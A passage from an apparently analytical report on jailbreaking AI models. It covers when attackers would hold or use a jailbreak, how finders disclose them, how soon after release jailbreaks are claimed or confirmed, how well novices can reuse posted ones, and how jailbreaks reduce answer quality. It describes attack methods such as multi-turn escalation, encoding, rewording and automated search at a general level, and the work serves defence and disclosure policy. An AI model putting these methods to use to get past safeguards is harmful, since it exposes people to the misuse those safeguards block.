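| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row uses a half-life of five years, roughly Ablon and Bogart's estimate for secret software flaws. The result depends heavily on the half-life, and the post gives no estimate of it for jailbreaks. With a half-life of six months, an attacker who waits the ideal time gains only about a fifth more than one who acts today, and a slightly impatient criminal would not wait.

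The result also depends on several other assumptions, including that value grows by equal steps. If value doubled whenever capability doubled, the best delay would be either zero or unlimited. An attacker with a half-life below 4.3 months would act at once, and one with a longer half-life would always gain by waiting another month. If value stopped growing after one doubling, because the model could by then do everything an attacker needed, he would never wait longer than 4.3 months. The author acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than the model assumes.

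The model also limits the attacker to one use. That is reasonable if using a jailbreak exposes it, but an attacker who could use it quietly now without shortening its life would not have to choose between using it today and next year. The formula also has the risk and the gain from waiting build up gradually, whereas in practice both often jump when a developer releases a new AI model. If the next AI model doubles the value of a jailbreak, waiting for it is worthwhile only when the jailbreak has a better than even chance of working on that model, however long it might have lasted on the old one.

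The author notes two further assumptions, that attackers plan in this way and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering new attacks. He thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software flaws, but offers no direct evidence. He also expects that some people who could find strong jailbreaks but have no use for current models will start looking when the models improve. In both cases, testers who judge by the jailbreaks they see today would underestimate what attackers will have later.

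If a developer repairs posted jailbreaks within a few weeks, their half-life is well under three months, so an unskilled person who finds one on a forum has reason to use it immediately. An attacker who plans ahead and has a private jailbreak might hold it until the next large jump in model capability.

### Finders who hold back a prompt

People who mean no harm may also keep jailbreaks private. Pliny usually publishes his methods. According to a Time article cited by Infobae, he began doing so after several companies ignored his private warnings. He says he wants people to understand the risks before malicious users exploit them, and he has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. On July 24, 2026, however, he announced that he was withholding a technique he claimed was universal. Outsiders cannot test it, so they have only his word and his record to go by. Developers learn from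 such an announcement that they may have a problem, but not what to fix.

By then a jailbreak could do more than embarrass a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged narrow jailbreak for hacking led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June. According to a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one option for ending the suspension was for Anthropic to make sure that nobody could jailbreak its models, though this might be impossible. Anyone who publishes a strong jailbreak now has to consider that a government may respond by cutting off everyone's access to the model.

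In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, was building software to generate realistic records of AI agents misbehaving, so that researchers could train systems to detect such behavior. He found that with a few hours' work he could turn one of the software's prompts into a reusable jailbreak that worked on models from several companies. He had planned to publish the code, but instead he reported the jailbreak to the developers he could reach and later described it in public without the prompt.

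He held the prompt back because anyone could have inserted a harmful request into it. He was willing to publish a general description because other researchers had already documented every technique the prompt combined, so the description would give an attacker little that was new. He also wanted developers and the public to know which models were vulnerable, though he recognised that a list of them would show attackers where to start. He offered the full prompt to affected developers and government AI safety institutes on request.

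### What posting costs and what silence costs

A public post reveals a jailbreak to attackers and the developer at the same time. Attackers can use it until the developer repairs the safeguard, and other developers with the same weakness can also see the post and start on a fix. A private jailbreak helps only the finder and the people they give or sell it to, but it can keep working until somebody else finds it or the developer notices how it is being used.

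Whether a public or a private jailbreak is worse depends on how much help an attacker needs. The attacker in the earlier example needed 36 answers and could ask for a new one every two days. A public jailbreak that lasts a week would give him four answers, while a private one that lasts three months would give him all 36. If serious harm takes sustained help, one attacker with a private jailbreak may be worse than hundreds of people trying a public one for a week. If a single answer is enough, the public jailbreak is clearly worse, since every attacker who sees the post before the repair can get his answer.

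The risk of keeping a jailbreak private also depends on who found it. A criminal has a working method and intends to use it, whereas a researcher exposes nobody directly but leaves the weakness for someone else to discover. Soon after Barton-Cooper's discovery, Pliny independently developed a jailbreak with a similar approach. This is only one case, but it shows that someone else can find a similar method even if the first finder is careful not to share it.

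The case for posting also assumes that the developer acts on what it learns, and sometimes the developer does not. The security company LayerX told Anthropic that a few sentences claiming a legitimate purpose were enough to make Claude attack a computer network. The Spokesman-Review reports that the weakness had not been fixed weeks later. A fix might have stopped some malicious users, but also companies that test their own networks. When a developer accepts a weakness in this way, posting it helps attackers and brings no benefit unless public pressure changes the developer's mind.

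### Reporting a jailbreak without posting it

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also tell only the developer until it is fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has access that few others do, works this way with developers that have agreed to it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the institute's researchers describes how his team worked with OpenAI to find attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic to find attacks on classifiers. In both cases the team reported the attacks and helped fix them.

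Independent finders can report jailbreaks through an intermediary such as 0DIN, which CybersecTools' *0DIN Multi-Model Guardrail Jailbreak* describes as an initiative founded by Mozilla. 0DIN publishes summaries of jailbreaks and keeps the full prompts for paying subscribers. The time between report and publication varies widely. 0DIN (2026) received one jailbreak affecting three Claude models on August 19, 2025 and published its entry almost a year later, but it published another, which affected eight models from five companies, after three days. It rated both as low in severity. Subscribers can use the prompts to test their own systems, but each additional subscriber could also leak them.

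Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the existing routes for reporting jailbreaks are badly inadequate. Both write partly from experience, as Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. In August 2026 they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report them. Both companies ran bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to be accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement and submit their work for grading against criteria they could not see. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. It was unclear whether participants could warn another company whose models had the same weakness.

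Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google held that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines and that users can report bad answers within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and that Google's forms have no place to describe a jailbreak method. When Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated message.

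Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is partly to blame for the secrecy, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff later. They also argue that strict nondisclosure agreements can encourage the publicity they are meant to prevent. A finder who refuses to sign has no safe way to report, and many post on X instead. A malicious finder may sell the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, because anyone can use a prompt that becomes public before the flaw is repaired, but they object to keeping it secret indefinitely.

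After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic set up a looser program for hacking. Anyone can report a Fable 5 jailbreak without an agreement, tell other companies about it, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. The program does not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a similar program for weapons, and they want every developer to publish its criteria for judging severity. They think agreements should keep the full prompt and the harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

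In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, judge them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. It would keep the jailbreaks secret for a limited time while developers fixed the flaws, then credit and pay the finder. The proposal is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that center's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore it.

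Such a clearinghouse would mainly attract people who are undecided about what to do with a jailbreak, including researchers who now stay silent and enthusiasts who now post publicly. It would do little about an attacker who is saving a jailbreak for a better model, although more reports would make it more likely that someone else submits the same one first. The clearinghouse would also be a target, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose identity checks for people who submit jailbreaks and secure storage for the data that developers share. The clearinghouse would also have to control which of its staff and outside experts could read the prompts.

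## How soon after a model's release jailbreaks appear

News of a jailbreak often appears within days of a model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Later that month, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

A statement about how soon a model was jailbroken could refer to any of four events: someone publicly claimed a jailbreak, the developer or an independent tester confirmed a narrow jailbreak, one of them confirmed a universal jailbreak, or someone posted a working method that anyone can copy. Each event has its own delay, measured from the model's release.

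The events don't have to happen in that order. Confirming a universal jailbreak also ends the wait for a narrow one. But testers can confirm a universal jailbreak before release without any public claim, and a public claim may never be confirmed. An unskilled attacker mainly needs the posted method, so the exposure window, the time between a jailbreak's posting and its repair, starts only when somebody posts it.

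### Pliny's claim about Claude Fable 5

Within about two days of the release, Pliny announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used several AI agents to get useful information from it on hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the system prompt, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the prompt was genuine.

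Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak. The company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all large language models and does not disable the classifiers. Anthropic also examined Pliny's examples and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information that was already public. It reviewed recent use more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

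This reply concedes part of the claim. If Pliny got Fable 5 to continue after refusing, the model's refusal training, which is a safeguard, failed in those conversations. In *Explained*, Kumari cites Microsoft's broader definition of a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail. By that definition, Pliny may well have had a narrow jailbreak, but Anthropic counts only failures of its strongest safeguards on the most dangerous topics.

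Some of Pliny's topics could not have tested those safeguards. According to VPN Central, Fable 5's extra safeguards cover offensive hacking, biological and chemical misuse, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The list does not include psychological manipulation, so an answer about it is not evidence that the classifiers failed. Answers about hacking and chemistry could be evidence if they contained what the classifiers were built to block, but Anthropic says they did not.

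It can also be unclear which model wrote an answer. Fable 5's safeguards divert requests in sensitive areas to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. That could explain why some of Pliny's answers came from another model, although SecurityWeek gives no reason. Diversion is common even in ordinary use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on one test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus, for 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average across tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them.

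The lack of evidence in Anthropic's logs is also not strong proof that nothing happened, because a jailbreak that fools the company's classifiers may escape any review that depends on similar tools. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* found no independent check of either side's position and no established public system for tracking such claims comparable to the one for software flaws.

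In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, released the first version of a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Kumari describes it as a way of measuring attempts to get past safeguards against hacking. A common scale like this might have narrowed the argument over definitions, but it could not have established whether Pliny's screenshots were real.

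### Findings on other models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks for an AI agent. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Willison (2026) linked to AISI's findings on April 30, when GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

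The six hours are the time experts spent working, not the time since release. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers used to need only minutes.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, before its general release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, apparently without making the model less capable.

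Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read OpenAI's exact policy wording, the reasoning of the AI system that reviews answers, and the classifiers' verdicts during testing. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's blog had no post on Sol's safeguards as of late November 2026, so the public account of these findings is OpenAI's.

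FAR.AI published Timm and colleagues' leaderboard, with results for four models, on July 29, 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that the testers ran about 1,500 combined attacks and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models. The test was deliberately not the hardest possible, since it left out adaptive attacks.

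Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that the British security company Mindgard got two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give instructions on biological weapons and contract killings. Mindgard told Moonshot on July 27 and wrote again about a week later, after which Moonshot opened an internal review. Mindgard's founder said the model began answering on a range of topics that its safeguards normally blocked, which suggests more than a narrow jailbreak. However, Mindgard earns its money by testing AI systems, and the article reports no independent check of its claims.

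Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which reran known attack strategies on 15 models, provides the best comparison for models released in 2025. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 11.16% of attacks that continued over several messages. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher for attacks over several messages. These rates do not by themselves show that a universal jailbreak exists.

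The table below is a selection, and a model's absence says nothing about whether anyone has jailbroken it.

| Model and release | Who, and when | What they showed | Did they post the method? | Independent confirmation | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cisco, months later | Attacks over several messages worked far more often than single ones | Strategies already known | Yes, Cisco's test | Not reported |
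| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Cisco, months later | 11.16% success over several messages | Strategies already known | Yes, Cisco's test | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | FAR.AI, by July 29, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for under $300 each | Most ingredients already public | Yes, FAR.AI's test | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, by April 30, 2026 | AISI, by April 30 | Universal jailbreak for hacking | No, AISI reported it to OpenAI | Yes, AISI's test | Several updates; AISI could not check the last |
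| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Pliny, within about two days | Screenshots on hacking, chemistry and other topics | Only in general terms | None | Classifiers not bypassed; some answers from another model, the rest public information |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, by July 2026 | Mindgard, July 2026 | Instructions related to biological weapons and killings | Not reported | None beyond Mindgard | Internal review |
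| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | FAR.AI, by July 29 | Universal jailbreaks for under $300 each | Most ingredients already public | Yes, FAR.AI's test | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 9, 2026 | AISI, before launch | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | No, AISI reported them to OpenAI | Yes, AISI's tests | Worked to reproduce and fix those reported |

Newer models have appeared since October 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker in which the security company Gray Swan compares both. The tracker's attack results for individual models cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads for someone else, rather than jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and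 biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but this general finding does not give a date for a jailbreak of either model.

### Why claims come so quickly

When a developer releases a model, jailbreakers already have techniques that worked on older models, and they can try many of them in an afternoon. Kumari cites a technique that Microsoft described in 2024, in which the user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a forbidden one. It could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Professional testers also reuse methods from one model to the next. OpenAI rehires red-teaming organisations so that they don't have to start from scratch at each launch.

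The formula for many people searching also applies to one person with many techniques. If a jailbreaker has 50 old techniques, and each has an independent 5% chance of still working on at least one request, the chance that at least one works is 92%. The chance is much lower if one safeguard stops all of them for the same reason. That may be why none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, although a universal jailbreak is also much harder to achieve than a single success against refusal training alone.

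Software can do much of the retrying. A week after Fable 5's release, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. The tests used an open-source toolkit in which one model attacks another and the software scores the answers. Because Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch, a team with only public access would have had only those few days to attack it. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

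The first person to announce a jailbreak of a new model gets most of the attention, which adds to the hurry. Someone who spends three days checking the result on other requests will probably be beaten by someone who posts a screenshot in an hour, so the first public claim tends to come from a person who did little checking. Daily Security Review describes this race to be first as a predictable part of every major release.

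### Why an early claim can prove little

A screenshot usually shows that a model gave an answer once. The model may have given the same answer without the jailbreak, because safeguards fail on plain requests too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, in its limited-access release, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, so an attacker would have needed no jailbreak for the other third. The best models on the same test refuse over 90%.

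Suppose a model answers a certain request one time in three, whatever technique the user tries. If someone tries ten old jailbreaks once each, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 98%, even though none has any effect. The jailbreaker may sincerely believe that one of them works. To rule out chance, he would have to repeat the plain request and the jailbroken one many times and compare how often the model answers each, much as Maple and colleagues do when they calculate the resilience gap, but a person racing to be first has little reason to do that.

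A jailbreak that reliably defeats refusal training may still fail against the complete system. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for Sol without a jailbreak. With the safeguards in place, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's first tests and on none after further fixes.

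The zero applies only to that one jailbreak, and AISI's findings show that others existed. Still, the gap between 83% and 10% is a good reason to ask which safeguards were running when someone claims a success. The same question applies to developers' own figures. OpenAI's standard jailbreak test, which it reports separately, covers the model without its production classifiers, so the result describes only one layer of the safeguards.

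A model's settings also affect how easily it can be jailbroken. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by almost 45 percentage points. Two people using different settings can therefore make opposite claims about the same model on the same day and both be right.

### What the dates can establish

Pliny publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within about two days of its release. Daily Security Review considers a delay of days typical of earlier releases, although that is a journalist's judgment rather than a count. The time to a first claim is a poor measure of how strong a safeguard is. Seven weeks after Pliny's claim, Fable 5 withstood the FAR.AI attacks that broke Grok 4.5 hundreds of times.

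Most models probably have narrow jailbreaks on the day of release, since old techniques often still work on some requests. Cisco found that every model it tested was at some risk from repeated attempts. But a jailbreak is confirmed only when someone tests for it, which may be well after release. Cisco tested Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 alongside GPT-5.4, which came out months after them, so its results don't show how soon either of the older models was first narrowly jailbroken.

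Testers can confirm a universal jailbreak before a model is released, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok 4.5, which came out in July, confirmation took at most four weeks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmation came months after release, but FAR.AI might have found the same jailbreaks on the first day if it had looked then.

Seven weeks after Fable 5's release, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for the model, though Pliny had by then claimed to be withholding one. Users had been able to access the model for only about a month of that time, because US government restrictions kept it offline until July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

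The evidence is thinnest on how long it takes for a working method that anyone can copy to appear. In none of the cases in the table did the finder post a complete prompt that someone else then tested on a newly released model. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come closest, since most of the ingredients were public and each jailbreak cost little to find, but a novice would still have needed the software to combine and test them. The forum reply that vouched for Trim's Claude tutorial is much weaker evidence than a test. On topics that strong classifiers cover, a copyable method may take many months to appear, since Anthropic knew of no universal one nine months after it launched its improved classifiers. This estimate assumes that the company's view of forums is reasonably complete. The wait could be far shorter for models that rely mainly on refusal training.

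All these dates are also later than the discoveries behind them. If *t* is the time since release, then for any jailbreak that testers confirm and publish,

*t*<sub>found</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>confirmed</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>published</sub>

A jailbreak's publication date is only the latest date on which someone could have first found it. Attackers who keep their methods private never enter the record, and nondisclosure agreements may keep bug bounty participants silent. If no one has reported a universal jailbreak after several months, people may have failed to find one, or someone may have found one and not reported it.

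The public record also leaves out failed attempts. Suppose that one person posts a genuine jailbreak on the second day. If 20 people had tried, 5% of them succeeded, but if 2,000 had tried, 0.05% did. The record would look the same in both cases. Developers have traces of blocked requests in their logs, so they could publish roughly how many accounts had made serious attempts before the first success.

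## What an unskilled user gets from a posted jailbreak

In its simplest form, the collective attacker model treats a novice who reads a post as if he had the abilities of the person who wrote it. The earlier chain of probabilities instead gave him a 50% chance of making the jailbreak work, but that figure was made up. His real chances depend on whether the posted text still works when he tries it and whether he can adjust it if it fails. What he gains also depends on how good the AI's answers are.

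### Whether the text still works

In 2023, an unskilled user could often get a chatbot to answer forbidden questions just by pasting in a posted jailbreak. Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks they had collected on questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's rules forbade. Five of the jailbreaks had an attack success rate of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

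GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so jailbreaks account for only part of that 95%. They made the most difference on topics that the model usually refused. The average jailbreak raised the share of questions about illegal activity that the model answered from 5% to 52%. On political lobbying, the model answered 97% of questions without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak lowered that to 90%.

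The popular jailbreaks mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 between June and November 2023. Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of the model, and the largest families of jailbreaks succeeded on average 69% of the time on the March version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside one of the old prompts, and Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Plain requests still succeeded 42% of the time on that version, so a novice who pasted in a famous jailbreak would have done worse than one who simply asked.

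Less popular jailbreaks held up a little better. The best prompt from the small families still succeeded 87% of the time on the November version, compared with 48% for the best prompt from the large ones. This puts novices at a disadvantage, since they will probably find the popular prompts first. Rewording helped some popular prompts. Small random changes to a tenth of the words, which take no skill to make, raised the best one from 48% to 86%. But averaged over all the popular prompts, no rewording method got above 39%, which is still below the rate for plain requests.

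For their 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used instead of copying them. They assumed that exact public prompts would be less effective because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, but that the underlying mechanism would carry over into a new prompt. They did not report a comparison with the original prompts.

Tests by Anthropic staff support the first half of the assumption. In 2025 Anthropic applied a variety of known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test cases, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bug bounty participants and professional red-teamers, against the company's latest classifier. A handful got more than half of the harmful requests through, and the rest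 got almost none. Anthropic had already seen these jailbreaks and could have trained its classifiers on them, so the tests reveal little about new jailbreaks, but they are a fair guide to what happens when a novice relies on a post that the developer has also read.

### Moving a jailbreak to another model

A jailbreak that fails on one model may still work on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when this happens. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, put the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. Another AI model scored every answer from 0, for one that is harmless or irrelevant, to 1, for one that gives the attacker everything he asked for. From the ten scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub> they calculated two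 quantities:

strength = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub>) / 10

success = the highest of *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub>

They then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted a success score of at least 0.5 on another. They also measured how alike each pair of models was. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represents internally in the most similar way. Two models are alike to the extent that these sets of neighbors overlap:

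similarity = neighbor pairs that both models share / neighbor pairs found in either model

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed poor transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among the larger models.

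A novice can expect a jailbreak that works nearly every time to also work on a model very similar to the one it was made for, but one that worked once in a screenshot may not. However, he cannot measure how similar two hosted models are, because that requires access to their internals. Angell and colleagues also tested only open-weight models, without the classifiers that developers put around hosted ones. Two similar models behind different classifiers could respond very differently to the same jailbreak.

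The leaderboard offers some evidence on hosted models. Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that worked on most biological weapons requests to Grok 4.3, but none that did so on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains they tested, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks or more, so a newer model can fix one weakness and keep others. Since these techniques gave no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol, a novice may get the most from a public method on whichever capable service has the weakest safeguards.

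### Adapting a jailbreak to a new question

A novice can use a posted jailbreak without understanding it if it works as written for every question. If it doesn't, he has to change it without knowing which parts matter. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers altered a highly effective jailbreak one part at a time. Some changes made little difference, while removing other parts cut its success rate by almost half. Someone who had only copied the prompt would have to learn this by trial and error.

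Adapting a posted jailbreak is much harder when classifiers protect the model. Anthropic's 2025 public challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader checked each answer for detail. The four people who finished each spent at least three hours of active effort on the last answer alone, and they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth question. They knew their own methods better than a reader of a post would, so a novice would presumably need longer.

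Participants also learned from the grader when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could not do. Without that feedback, someone who lacked expertise might accept a wrong answer or keep rewriting a prompt that had already worked. In other respects, the challenge may overstate how hard jailbreaking is. Anthropic notes that the classifiers it later deployed may be easier to beat because they are smaller and aim to block fewer harmless requests. It also notes that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others.

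Clymer and colleagues' *E*(*r*), the time an attacker must spend on evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered, can reflect this if it has two parts:

*E*(*r*) = *a* + *c* × *r*

Here *a* is the one-time effort, in hours, of getting a jailbreak that works at all, and *c* is the time needed to adapt it to each question. Reading a post removes most of *a*, but *c* stays the same, or is higher for someone less skilled than the finder. Suppose the attacker needs 36 answers, as in the earlier example, and finding the jailbreak takes 50 hours. If each question then takes three hours of adaptation, the finder needs 158 hours and an equally skilled person with the post needs 108, so sharing saves about a third of the time. If each question takes five minutes, the finder needs 53 hours and the other person needs three. Sharing is therefore much more dangerous when a jailbreak needs little adaptation.

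Models that rely on refusal training are probably closer to the five-minute case. *Don't Listen To Me* also describes an experiment in which 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers classed them as novices and the rest as experts. Participants could try as often as they liked but received no sample jailbreaks.

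The experts got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, and some novices never got an answer. Much of the experts' advantage seems to have come from knowing what other people had posted, and a novice reading a forum post would have had much of that knowledge. Most of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing the same keywords, whereas 39 of the 46 novices began by asking directly for the story. Some novices found their own working approaches, which were more varied than the experts' prompts. The experiment covered one fairly mild request to a model that is now old, and the participants rated their own expertise, so it is weak evidence about requests involving weapons or about models with classifiers.

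### How good the answers are

In its challenge, Anthropic measured the quality of each answer by counting details that often appear when a model without safeguards answers the same question. Successful jailbreaks averaged a total of 38.7 points across the eight questions, compared with about 56 for the model without safeguards, so the jailbroken answers contained roughly 70% as much of this detail.

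That comparison probably exaggerates the loss. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they may have been able to get better answers. On six of the eight questions, their average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. On the second question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones, 4.8 against 4.4.

Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak helps novices. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours writing a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with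 only internet search.

This trial comes closest to testing what a novice gets from someone else's jailbreak, because the participants had one that worked and did not have to understand it. They got answers about virology from the model, so a failed jailbreak does not explain the result. But with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The jailbreak group also had technical problems early on and received an extra day because of them. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model considerably less capable, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same.

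Other researchers measure this loss with questions that have known answers. They compare a model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without − accuracy with) / accuracy without

The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. The name comes from *The Jailbreak Tax* by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025). To avoid grading dangerous answers, they made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions and then jailbroke them. They tested eight kinds of jailbreak, mainly on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some barely reduced accuracy, and others reduced it by up to 92%. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how much it reduced accuracy, and larger models fared no better than smaller ones. The researchers note that jailbreaks also lowered scores on general knowledge questions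 in earlier work on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in more capable models. They ran their 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. The table shows accuracy on each test, averaged over all the jailbreaks.

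| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology knowledge related to weapons (WMDP) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Practical virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
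| Gene cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The two studies may disagree because they used different jailbreaks. In the 2025 study, the methods that reduced accuracy the most had one AI model rewrite the request for another, and rewriting may remove information that even a very capable model cannot recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that kept the question intact, although 19 of the 28 encoded it. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, but stronger ones succeeded.

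For an attacker, the quality of the answers matters more than the percentage of capability the model loses to the jailbreak. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. So a novice whose jailbreak makes a new model less capable may still get better answers than from an older model with no safeguards. Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make models much less capable. Anthropic's 2025 report had treated this loss of capability as a further reduction in risk.

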